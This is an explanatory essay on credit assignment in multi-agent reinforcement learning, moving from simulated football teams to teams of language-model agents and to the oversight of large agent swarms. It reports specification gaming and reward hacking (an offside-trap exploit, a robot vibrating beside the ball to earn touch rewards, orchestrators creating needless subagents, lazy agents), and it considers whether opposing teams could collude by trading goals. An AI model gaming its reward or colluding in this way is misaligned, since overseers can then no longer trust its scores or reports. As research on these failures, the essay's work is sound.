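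Involving every attacker may barely improve results against the built-in bot. Fu and colleagues trained three attackers to choose their actions in sequence, as MAT does. In the drill against one defender and a goalkeeper, all three learned to pass the ball around before scoring, while players who chose independently took long shots. The passing team won 92.7% of its attempts, compared with about 90% for the independent players. With such a small gain, a team reward gives players hardly any incentive to stop relying on one scorer.

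## How do players exploit a flaw together, and is it collusion?

The teams that beat Google's built-in bot with one scorer and many decoys also exploited the bot's poor handling of offside. All ten outfield players learned to do this together. It is the clearest case of a joint exploit in simulated football, and Song and colleagues describe it in the earlier of their two 2023 studies.

### An offside trap that the bot walks into

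In football, attackers are in an offside position if they are in the opponents' half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. If a teammate then passes to them, the other team gets a free kick. The last opponent is usually the goalkeeper, so the deepest outfield defender determines how far forward attackers can go.

Song's trained players did not run back when the bot had the ball. They did this instead:

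1. All ten outfield players moved into the bot's half, leaving only their goalkeeper behind.
2. The bot's attackers kept going forward. With no outfield opponent behind the halfway line, they were easily offside.
3. The trained team took the free kick and passed to a teammate.
4. That player charged at the goal and shot.

The trick worked because the bot sometimes failed to recognise offside and defended poorly against a direct charge. Every policy that Song and colleagues trained against the hard bot ended up playing this way. Song and colleagues note in their later benchmark that the difficulty setting does little to change the bot's strategy, so making the bot harder would probably not have helped.

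No player could do this alone. If nine players go forward and one stays near its own goal, that player keeps the bot's attackers onside and faces them almost unaided. If each of the ten independently goes forward with probability p, the trap is complete with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99.

Two features of the training made it easier for ten players to reach such agreement. They shared one network, so a change that sent one player forward tended to send the others forward too. Identical policies helped here because every player had to do the same thing, though they were a handicap when two attackers had to run to different posts. The players also shared the reward for goals, so when the charging player scored, training reinforced the forward runs of all ten, including those who never touched the ball.

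A more precise division of credit would not have discouraged the exploit, because each player did help the team to score. Once nine players are forward, the trap works only if the tenth joins them, so each player's difference reward for going forward is the trap's full value. The problem was that beating this bot was a poor measure of playing good football.

The players didn't need to represent the offside rule either. Song and colleagues tried inputs with and without explicit offside information, and the players learned faster without it. Without any input that marked an attacker as offside, they could still learn that moving forward led to free kicks and goals.

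The same trap would be a respectable tactic for a human team, and the designers of the RoboCup team Gliders wrote a rule for a similar one. It counts as an exploit here because it depended on the opponent repeatedly falling for it. It was not collusion, because the ten players were teammates.

### Why rewards for defending did not remove it

Song and colleagues next tried to train better all-round teams with a method called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It builds up a pool of opponents over many generations:

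1. Every policy in the pool plays the others, and the system records the results in a table.
2. From this table, the system calculates a mixture of opponents that no single policy in the pool can beat on average.
3. A new policy trains against that mixture until it wins more than 90% of its matches or runs out of time. In the version that Song and colleagues used, it starts with the previous policy's networks.
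4. The new policy joins the pool.

The researchers included the built-in bot in the pool from the start. In one run, they also rewarded players for staying close to the nearest opponent, to encourage them to press and defend.

Policy 16 from this run did defend. It had two players back in a replay of one of the bot's attacks, but it lost to the bot overall. Policy 17 trained against a mixture of the bot and earlier policies. Its players gave up defending, returned to the offside trap, and beat the bot again.

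Song and colleagues explain that the bot attacks well, so a team that is just learning to defend can't easily stop it. Suppose a team wins 80% of matches with the trap, 30% with two players back but no organisation, and 85% with a well-organised defence. The team would have to get through the 30% stage to reach 85%, but training reinforces changes that help immediately, so it pushes the team back towards the trap.

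The team does especially badly at this stage because the first player to drop back ruins the trap for everyone but can't stop the bot alone. The reward for closeness may not have helped much, since a player could also earn it by standing next to one of the bot's defenders at the far end of the pitch.

The penalty for conceding had little influence on the exploit. When Song and colleagues removed it in a separate experiment against the bot, the team still reached a high win rate.

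### Changing the opponents

The researchers then replaced the bot in the pool with the highest-rated policies from other training runs, in which players had received different rewards. These policies were not especially strong, but they played in different ways, so exploiting a single weakness was not enough to beat them all.

They also varied the starting points for training, because a new policy that starts from its predecessor's networks keeps its predecessor's habits. They trained some policies against opponents with a particular style, such as the pressing team that made passing worthwhile.

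The last stage was *league training*, which adds opponents trained only to find weaknesses. A *main agent* trains throughout, mostly against the opponents it has most trouble beating. In each generation, a new *exploiter* trains only against the latest main agent. A copy of the exploiter then joins the pool of opponents, so the main agent has to learn to beat it. Exploiters can also have different rewards, so that one trained to attack tests the main agent's defence and one trained to defend tests its attack.

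The teams from this stage defended by zone and crossed the ball from the wings. Song and colleagues changed the opponents, the starting points and the rewards, so their results don't show which change mattered most. League training was also slow. Late in the process, each main agent or exploiter needed one or two days to reach an 80% win rate. The process made the main agent harder to exploit, but new exploiters kept finding ways to beat it.

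Exploiters would also miss some kinds of flaw. If an error in the simulator's physics let players shoot impossibly hard, both the main agent and the exploiter could learn to use it. Their matches might still look competitive, and neither would have a reason to stop using the error.

### Flaws in the simulator and the reward

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give a general name to behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. They argue that such behaviour lies on a spectrum with welcome surprises, and that there is no objective way to separate the two. It is easier to find out what a suspicious behaviour depends on, because researchers can change one thing at a time:

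| What the advantage depends on | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|
| An opponent's weakness | A different opponent |
| The simulator's physics or rules | Corrected physics or rules, with the same opponent |
| The reward | A corrected reward, followed by more training |
| Secret cooperation with an opponent | An opponent that trained separately |

When Liu and colleagues trained DeepMind's simulated humanoids without the drill priors, players in two of three training runs rolled along the ground instead of running. In the third, they ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. This was legal because the simulator had no rule against handball. Since these players lost to those that ran and kicked, the behaviour is better evidence of poor training than of a profitable exploit.

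Krakovna and colleagues give a clearer example of a simulator flaw, though not from football. A simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had wrongly assumed that the physics would make walking the natural way to move.

RoboCup has faced exploits for most of its history. In 1997, AT-Humboldt's kick was faster than the simulator's developers had thought possible. A more recent case is the dribble that FC Portugal introduced at the 2022 3D league tournament, which it won. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) explain in *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* that the robot kept the ball between its feet as it moved. Any player, even the goalkeeper, could get past all the opponents and score, and defenders could hardly take the ball without committing a foul.

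The league responded with a new rule for 2023 that made it a foul for a player to keep the ball within 12 centimetres of itself for more than five seconds while no opponent was within 75 centimetres. The rule made the old dribble unusable, but it also gave defenders an incentive to back off and wait for the foul.

FC Portugal retrained its dribble to obey the rule and won again in 2023, so the team didn't depend entirely on the old dribble, though one tournament isn't enough to tell how much it had helped. Unlike the offside trap, the dribble needed only one player. The rule change worked quickly because the organisers could see the problem and describe it with two distances and a time limit.

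Leagues sometimes ban tactics that were not clear exploits. Abreu and colleagues report that FC Portugal scored 38% of its goals at RoboCup 2021 from a kick-off routine in which a robot sprinted at the ball. The league's 2026 kick-off rule prevents most solo goals of this kind.

Players can also exploit their reward when the opponent and the simulator work as intended. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a well-known example. Because possession matters in football, designers rewarded a robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This is an anecdote, not a measured experiment, but the incentive is easy to see. If a goal earned 1 and each touch earned 0.01, a robot that touched the ball ten times a second would earn as much as a goal every ten seconds.

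Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that lack the potential form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, describes an earlier experiment with a simulated bicycle. The learner received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

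In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the learner can repeat the two steps forever. Potential-based shaping would remove this gain, as it did for the two defenders who passed the ball back and forth. For the robot, it would mean subtracting the reward for a touch whenever the robot lost contact with the ball.

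A designer can also cap the value of an intermediate reward. Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* describes a team for RoboCup's 1998 tournament whose programs evolved through selection and random changes. A player got credit for a kick only if it then saw the ball roll out of kicking range, so vibrating beside the ball would not have counted. All the kicks in a match together could improve a player's score by at most 0.01, compared with 1 for a goal, so once a team could score goals, it had almost nothing to gain from kicking for its own sake.

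These examples of reward exploits all involve a single learner. The closest football example of a joint exploit is the needless passing that Song and colleagues saw when they rewarded passes, since a pass takes at least two players.

### Two teams that stopped defending

A replay from the PSRO run looks more suspicious. Two of the trained policies played each other, and each team stood around the other's penalty area while nobody went back to defend. Each side seemed to be giving the other free chances to score.

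Song and colleagues attribute this to inherited habits rather than an agreement. The first policy learned to charge forward because this beat the bot. Later policies started with its networks and needed only small improvements, such as more accurate shooting or better dribbling, to beat the older ones. Both teams therefore inherited the same bad habit from the first policy.

Their explanation fits how the players worked, because the networks had no memory of earlier play. A player could respond to where its opponents were now, but it couldn't punish them for something they had done a minute before. That would rule out many kinds of bargain, including one in which each team leaves its goal open only if the other has done so before.

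Researchers could test the explanation by making one team defend. If the other team was keeping to a bargain, it should change its behaviour, perhaps by defending as well. If it was following a habit, it should keep charging forward even though this no longer worked as well. Song and colleagues don't report such a test, so inheritance is the most plausible explanation but hasn't been proven.

### When would trading goals pay?

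Two opponents could have a reason to let each other score if the reward for a goal is larger than the penalty for conceding one. Song and colleagues tried a reward of +1 for scoring and −0.2 for conceding. If each team scores once, each receives

1 − 0.2 = 0.8

When the reward for scoring is larger than the penalty for conceding, two teams that trade goals evenly both gain, even though the score stays level. With +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, each team's net reward from a trade is 1 − 1 = 0, so neither gains.

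This arithmetic shows an incentive to trade goals, but no one observed teams making such a bargain. Song and colleagues used the −0.2 penalty only in training against the built-in bot, which doesn't learn and so could not have learned to trade goals. In the run where both teams stopped defending, goals scored and conceded had equal weights of 5, so trading goals gave each team a net team reward of 5 − 5 = 0. The scorer and the player who made the last pass each got an extra 0.2, which was small compared with the weight of 5 on each goal.

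The order of the goals also matters. With a discount factor of 0.995, the team that concedes first receives −0.2 immediately and 0.995ᵏ for a goal it scores k steps later. It gains from the trade only if k is 321 or less, so it has to score within about 32 seconds.

In Song's training, even a quick reply would not have taught a team to concede on purpose. Each learning segment ended at a goal, so a team that conceded got no credit for scoring afterwards. But the smaller penalty could still encourage both sides to play an open game. Suppose both teams attack all the time, somebody is certain to score, and each has an even chance of doing so first. The expected reward for each is

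0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

If cautious play reduces each team's chance of scoring the next goal to 10%, each team's expected reward is only 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. Both teams would do better in the open game, and neither would have to concede a goal on purpose. If rewards and penalties were equal, each team would average zero in either kind of game.

Trading goals can benefit some players even when the rewards cancel out for the team as a whole. In the earlier example of different rewards by position, forwards got 1.5 for a goal and −0.5 for conceding, while defenders got 0.5 and −1.5. If each team scored once, a forward would net +1 and a defender −1. Forwards would therefore have a reason to favour an open game, while their own defenders would have a reason to avoid one.

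Under Andre and Teller's scoring scheme, evolved teams that met in a tournament would have benefited from trading goals. Lower scores were better. A draw gave 30 points, and each goal a team scored took off one point, up to a limit of ten. Conceding a goal didn't affect a team's score unless it changed the result. A 5–5 draw would therefore leave both teams on 25 instead of the 30 they would get from a 0–0 draw, improving their chances of being copied into the next generation. Andre and Teller don't report that any teams did this. Evolution would also have favoured a team that stopped trading goals and won, because a win gave only 10 points.

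At one stage, conceding a goal carried almost no penalty for DeepMind's 2019 players, but opposing teams could not trade goals because the first goal ended the match. Conceding on purpose would also have lowered an agent's rating and made the system more likely to replace it.

None of these researchers documents collusion between opposing teams in simulated football, but they were not looking for it, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A better test would let two teams with memory play each other repeatedly, with several goals possible in each match and a smaller penalty for conceding. Researchers could then match each team against an unfamiliar opponent of similar strength. If both teams conceded often to each other but defended well against unfamiliar opponents, this would be evidence of collusion.

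### Why winning does not reveal an exploit

Policy 17 did better than policy 16 against the built-in bot, although policy 17's players had stopped defending. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that policy 17 was the better team. The result depended on the opponent, which can happen even when no team has an obvious flaw.

Liu and colleagues found a cycle among DeepMind's 2019 teams. In a million matches among ten teams, team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Such results are *non-transitive*, meaning that A may not do better than C even if A does better than B and B does better than C.

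These percentages alone don't prove there was a cycle, because they include draws. B won the remaining 40.3% of its matches against A, so if more than 19.4% of their matches were draws, B won more often than A. But Liu and colleagues also applied a method called *Nash averaging* to the results, and it gave weight to all three teams, which is better evidence that each had an advantage over another.

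A single rating for each team doesn't show this pattern. B had the highest Elo rating of the ten teams and A was fifth, so the ratings predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time, but B won about 40%. Elo ratings also depend on who enters the tournament. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will get a high rating if most of the other players choose scissors.

Nash averaging deals with this by treating the choice of team as a game. Two people each choose a team, or probabilities for choosing among several, and each tries to beat the other's choice. The method finds probabilities that nobody can beat on average and uses them to weight the teams.

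Suppose A beats B by an average of one goal, B beats C by two, and C beats A by three. The weights are 2/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 1/6 for C. Against opponents in these proportions, every team averages zero:

- A: 1 × 3/6 − 3 × 1/6 = 0
- B: −1 × 2/6 + 2 × 1/6 = 0
- C: 3 × 2/6 − 2 × 3/6 = 0

With a simple average over the other teams, B and C tie at +0.5. If two more copies of C enter, B's average rises to +1.25 although B hasn't improved. Under Nash averaging, the three copies of C split the original weight of 1/6, so they don't affect the other teams' evaluations.

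The weights can also expose a team that depends on one weak opponent. Suppose a new team beats C by ten goals but loses to both A and B by two. Its simple average of +2 makes it look like the best of the four, but its weighted average is 10 × 1/6 − 2 × 5/6 = 0.

In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues used their three weighted teams to evaluate the players. In the humanoid study, they used Nash averaging during training to decide which agents to copy, which limited how much an agent could gain by beating many near-identical opponents.

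No weighting of opponents can make up for those missing from the pool. If every team in the pool has given up defending, charging forward may look like a sound strategy whatever the weights. PSRO uses the same kind of calculation to choose training opponents, but policy 17 still returned to the offside trap.

A more direct test would be to correct only the bot's handling of offside and replay the matches. The drop in the trained team's win rate would show how much the team had relied on the flaw. But researchers can run this test only once they know what the flaw is, and Song and colleagues discovered theirs by watching replays of a team that was already winning.

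## Do teams of language-model agents show the same problems?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly writes text, calls a tool such as a web search or a code editor, and reads the result. When several agents write a program or a research report together, often only the finished work gets a score. That score is a team reward, and as with a goal in football, we still have to work out which agent earned it.

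### How the teams work

In one common design, an *orchestrator* splits the task and hands out the parts. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes orchestrators that create *subagents* during the task and give each one a role description, a model, tools and context. The subagents work in parallel and report back. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 subagents.

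Other teams consist of peers who debate an answer or check one another's work. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained teams with no leader or assigned roles. Identical copies of one model work at the same time and decide when to send or read messages. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) combines the two designs. An orchestrator sets tasks, but a subagent with no tasks left becomes a reviewer, with a new prompt and new tools.

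Language-model agents usually get their roles from prompts. A role prompt lets agents that run on the same model act differently, much as a shirt number lets two simulated footballers with a shared network run to different posts.

### One reward for every word

Football's PPO teams learn from a value function. Language-model teams often learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem instead. Jha's system makes eight independent team attempts and gives each a reward R. Everything that the members of a team wrote then gets the same advantage:

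Adv = (R − average R of the eight teams) / (standard deviation of R)

If two of the eight teams succeed at equal cost, every *token* (a word or part of a word) their members wrote gets an advantage of about 1.7, and every token from the six failing teams gets about −0.6. Even the tokens of a member who only hindered a successful team get 1.7. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a run in which one member made only wrong claims but received as much team reward as the members who made the useful discoveries.

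Training can still improve a team when all its agents share one learning signal. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists it hires. All the agents use the same weights, share a message board and learn from one collective advantage. After 200 training steps, their average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. TiZero's footballers also learned to cooperate when each received the same reward, after a great deal of training.

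When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each agent for its own success, cooperation got worse. Messages use tokens, which reduce the sender's reward, so an agent that helps a teammate loses reward and gains nothing in return. Similarly, when Balch rewarded only the robot nearest the ball, none of the robots learned to keep goal. Both experiments used crude individual rewards, so they don't show that more careful ways of dividing credit would fail.

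### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI avoided part of the problem by training the orchestrator and leaving its subagents fixed. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that it is unclear which agent deserves the credit and that training all of them together is unstable. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each subagent did. With fixed subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports like search results and learn only from its own decisions. The standard Google football benchmark simplifies credit assignment in a similar way, with one learner and ten scripted teammates.

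The team still had to reward against two failures. In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator does all the work itself and never learns to delegate. A bonus for creating subagents discourages this, but it encourages *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The team therefore added a bonus for completed subtasks:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

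Both weights shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result. This matters because an orchestrator could earn the completion bonus by handing out trivial subtasks. Football researchers had the same problem when they rewarded passes and their agents made needless ones. The Kimi Team doesn't report how often either failure occurred.

Training also limits *critical steps*, which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

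critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If three subagents need 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator needs one, the stage takes 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of work into 18, 17 and 17, the stage takes only 19, so it is better to divide the work evenly.

On broad web searches, the trained team raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0% and worked up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But according to Kimi's announcement of the model, the orchestrator and the subagents could each take up to 100 steps in the WideSearch test. The team could therefore do far more work in total, so the higher score doesn't show that teamwork itself helped.

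Avalon-M1 shows that fixed subagents aren't always necessary. However, it has 120 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, so joint training might still be harder at Kimi K2.5's scale.

### Lazy agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns to solve mathematics problems. A planning agent sets goals and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or copied or summarised the planning agent's message, so the planning agent did almost all the work.

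To measure laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. A small change means the turn had little influence. DeepMind's researchers measured a footballer's influence on its teammate in much the same way.

The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, and the team's results were poor:

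| System (7-billion-parameter model) | MATH500, a set of 500 problems | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 52.0 |
| One agent, trained alone | 75.5 | 55.1 |
| Two agents, trained with Zhang's method | 78.6 | 58.4 |

*Source: Zhang and colleagues.*

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to how ReMA averages over turns. Each turn counts for a half in a correct solution that takes two turns, and for a sixth in one that takes six. Other things being equal, training reinforces a turn three times as strongly when it leads to the shorter solution. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the averaging favored them.

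The researchers say that the averaging also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but it should disfavour them, because training then discourages a short conversation more strongly than a long one. Averaging can therefore explain laziness only if enough of the short, lazy conversations reach the right answer.

This cause is different from the one in football, where a weaker player stops shooting because its teammate is better. Sharing weights had solved the laziness problem in the grid-world task Fetch, but it didn't prevent it in ReMA. ReMA's two agents use the same weights, but a single network can learn to do little whenever its prompt gives it the reasoning role.

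Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the MATH500 score of the ReMA team from 74.4 to 75.6, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. Zhang's method makes three larger changes:

- It removes the averaging over turns.
- It adds a bonus for influence, averaged over similar messages from different attempts so that the exact wording matters less.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this when it makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

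On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the full method scored 52.3. It scored 45.3 without the influence bonus, 47.9 without the change to averaging, and 50.6 without restarts. But a confident mistake can also have a lot of influence, so an influential message isn't always useful. The printed formula for influence seems to have the wrong sign, because it gives a lower score to a message that makes the next reply more likely. This is presumably a misprint, since both agents' influence rose during training.

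### Replaying a conversation

Difference rewards need replays, which are difficult in many games but easier in a conversation, because a conversation is only text. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called C3 that uses this advantage. C3 goes back to one message, writes several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each.

Suppose an agent writes two possible plans and its teammate completes each one four times. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, their success rates are 0.75 and 0.25. The first plan gets a credit of +0.5 and the second −0.5.

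Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy of this credit by continuing each message another 16 times. Message rankings based on four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the rankings based on 16. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 had an only slightly higher correlation, 0.73. A critic that predicted each message's value, as COMA's critic does for a player's actions, reached a correlation of only 0.29.

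Replay works only if the record contains everything that affects the agents. Restoring the text won't undo a change an agent made to a website or bring back an email it sent.

Other methods remove an agent instead of changing its message. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, with a Solver, which gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result when the Solver works alone. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which masks one worker at a time in a team with a planner and several workers.

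| Method | Test | Shared reward | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, two agents | MATH500 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| Li's method, two agents | MATH500, average of four models | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| SHARP, planner and workers | Average of four question-answering benchmarks | 30.8 | 32.6 |

*Sources: Chen and colleagues; Li and colleagues; *Who Deserves the Reward?*.*

C3's gain looks impressive and held up over five training runs, but each message could be at most 512 tokens long. In a test with a 2,048-token limit and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for a method with a central critic. The team trained on a shared score became unstable late in that test, which supports Moonshot's concern about joint training.

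Li's method improved MATH500 scores for all four models, but its other results were mixed. One model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 57.5 to 45.0. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, so even its gains are weak evidence for it.

SHARP also rewards agents for using their tools correctly, so its gain may not come entirely from dividing credit. SHARP describes the credit as Shapley-based, but each worker's share is a difference reward.

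By this measure, only 13% of subagents in the trained SHARP team were useful and 4% were harmful. The other 83% made no difference to whether the answer was correct. Some of these may have contributed nothing useful. Others may have found the same fact as a teammate, like two defenders marking the same striker, so removing either one would not have changed the result.

C3 also had trouble finding small contributions, which can be as hard to credit as a footballer's decoy run. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves, ranked the messages using each half, and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.64 in a team of two, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of opening message hardly mattered, so there was little to rank. The number of agents didn't directly make the estimates noisier.

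Judging messages directly takes less compute because it needs no replays. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research team in which a judge rates each subagent's report. Helpful reports receive no penalty when the team fails, and harmful ones receive no reward when it succeeds. However, if the judge rates a report wrongly, the credit will be wrong too.

### Do prompted roles hold?

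Training on the final result can make an agent abandon its role without lowering the score. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes a system in which one module finds documents and another, the Reader, is supposed to answer from them. After training, the Reader answered from memory regardless of the documents, yet accuracy did not fall. As with the offside trap, nobody could have detected the problem from the results alone.

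The proposed remedy, Role Anchor, compares the Reader's predictions under its role prompt with those under a neutral prompt, and penalises the Reader if training changes the difference. With Role Anchor, the system kept using its documents and was just as accurate.

Agents can also drift from their roles without any training. In a long conversation, an agent reads more and more text from teammates with other jobs, while its role prompt stays the same. *ATC* (2026) reports a pilot study in which agents that left their role tended to move into a teammate's, with a correlation of 0.76. For example, an agent that should check a plan might start writing one.

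*Drift No More* (2026) examined 200 conversations among ten agents, totaling 14,832 turns. A separate language model judged whether each turn had drifted. Agents that drifted from their role also tended to lose track of the task (correlation 0.78) and of the latest shared information (0.72). Better prompts and reminders of earlier text improved the results by at most 0.03. All the agents used a small model with eight billion parameters, so stronger agents may keep to their roles better.

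An agent can also stick too closely to its role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may put its role's objective ahead of the team's goal. A search agent might keep searching after the team has what it needs, like a forward who joins every attack and leaves the defence exposed.

But a change of role isn't always a fault. CMUnited's midfielders switched positions to fill gaps, and Avalon-M1's agents changed how they divided work as training went on. In software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% of hires, and the share of attempts with a peer review rose from 40% to 67%. The share of initial plans that split the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. Nobody rewarded these changes separately, and all the agents used the same weights.

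### Is a team better than one agent?

A team usually does more computation than a single agent, and that alone can improve results. If one agent solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent copies solves it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 0.76

The copies reach 76% without communicating, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer. To show that teamwork helps, a team has to beat independent copies, or one agent that thinks for longer, using the same amount of compute.

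Teams of language-model agents often do no better than a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better across three model families. One likely reason is that agents lose information when they summarise their work for one another, whereas a single agent keeps all the information in its context.

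*PACE* (2026), which pools comparisons of this kind, includes one exception in which two team designs beat a majority vote among independent answers by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points at similar cost.

Avalon-M1's results are more favourable to teams. Its team of eight specialists beat the single-agent version on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the team scored 39.0% and the single agent 23.8%. The team did no better at coding. When the single agent could use as many tokens as the team, it achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent copies, with a selector to choose the best answer, scored about as well as the team.

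The team's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the eight copies. Teamwork also seems to require training. When the researchers put two other models into the same organisation, each did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

Jha and colleagues found the clearest gain in quality, and they matched both training and token budgets. Their agents searched a branching maze in which every copy saw the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits tended to explore the same paths. Communicating agents repeated almost 50% less work than independent copies and beat them by up to 9.4 percentage points.

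In a second task, each agent held one number and the team had to list them all in order. Teams of eight solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. No agent could solve this task without messages, so it tests coordination and doesn't show that a team is better than one well-informed agent. Larger teams also need more reliable communication. If each transfer succeeds 95% of the time, an agent that needs every teammate's number gets them all 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen.

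Both tasks were simple, and the models had fewer than two billion parameters. Still, the maze results suggest that a team should help when the work divides naturally and one agent doesn't have to rediscover what another has found.

None of these experiments shows that specialists are better than generalists. Avalon-M1's specialists scored about the same as independent copies, and Jha's agents had no assigned roles. A direct test would compare the same agents with and without role prompts, using the same messages and budget.

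### How closely football matches

| Pattern | Football | Language-model teams | Status of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal reward can train a team | TiZero | Avalon-M1 and Jha's teams | Shown by experiment in both |
| An agent becomes lazy | Half field offense | ReMA | Shown in both, with partly different causes |
| Simple individual rewards harm teamwork | Balch's robots | Jha's teams | Shown by experiment in both |
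| Bonuses for teamwork backfire | Humanoids paid to pass | Kimi's spurious parallelism | Measured in football, reported without figures for Kimi |
| Dividing credit improves results | TAR² in short drills | C3 and SHARP | Shown in small teams or short tasks |
| Copies of one network take different roles | Scorers and decoys | Jha's teams | Shown by experiment in both |
| Larger teams hide small contributions | Noise grows with each teammate | C3's ten-agent chain | Argued for football, measured in a few text teams |

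Language agents start with more skills than simulated footballers. DeepMind's humanoids needed hours to learn to get up after a fall, whereas ReMA's agents solved 75% of the MATH500 problems before any training. Unlike a lazy footballer, which may never have learned to shoot, a lazy language agent may only need a reminder. Experiments in which a better prompt helped suggest this, although the prompt solved only part of the problem.

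Language agents can also explain what they did, and their explanations could be used to divide credit. Li and colleagues tested this by having each agent rate itself and its partner. After a correct answer, the agent with the higher rating got a slightly larger reward, and after a wrong answer it got a larger penalty. On MATH500, one model scored 59.2 with this scheme and 57.8 with a shared reward, while another model scored the same with both. The scheme also gives an agent a reason to rate itself highly whenever it expects the answer to be right, even if its partner did the work. There is therefore still little evidence that explanations help to assign credit.

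Simulated footballers on the same team often share a network too, but sharing one matters more for language agents that check one another's answers. Suppose three agents vote, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 22% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, no better than one agent alone. For copies of one model, the error rate is probably somewhere in between.

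Li and colleagues also compared a pair of different models, one much smaller than the other, with two copies of the larger model. When both pairs learned from a shared reward, the mixed pair scored about the same on MATH500 and ten points lower on AMC23. Because the smaller model was weaker, this doesn't show whether different models catch more of each other's mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to compare mixed and matching pairs of equally capable models.

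## What can overseers of many cooperating agents learn from football?

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude Mythos 5 had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search worked. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters in 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, without human input, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

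The sessions used 215.6 million tokens. If all of that were ordinary English, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about five years to read it. Overseers of a team this size have to choose what to read and what to test. Football researchers faced a smaller version of this problem. They could watch a replay of any match and still not know which players deserved credit for a goal.

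### Who caused the failure?

*Failure attribution* is a form of credit assignment that identifies which agent, at which step, caused a team to fail. Researchers usually study it by giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking it to identify the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, Who&When. A model that read the whole record at once named the right agent in 51 to 54% of failures, but the right step in only about 13%.

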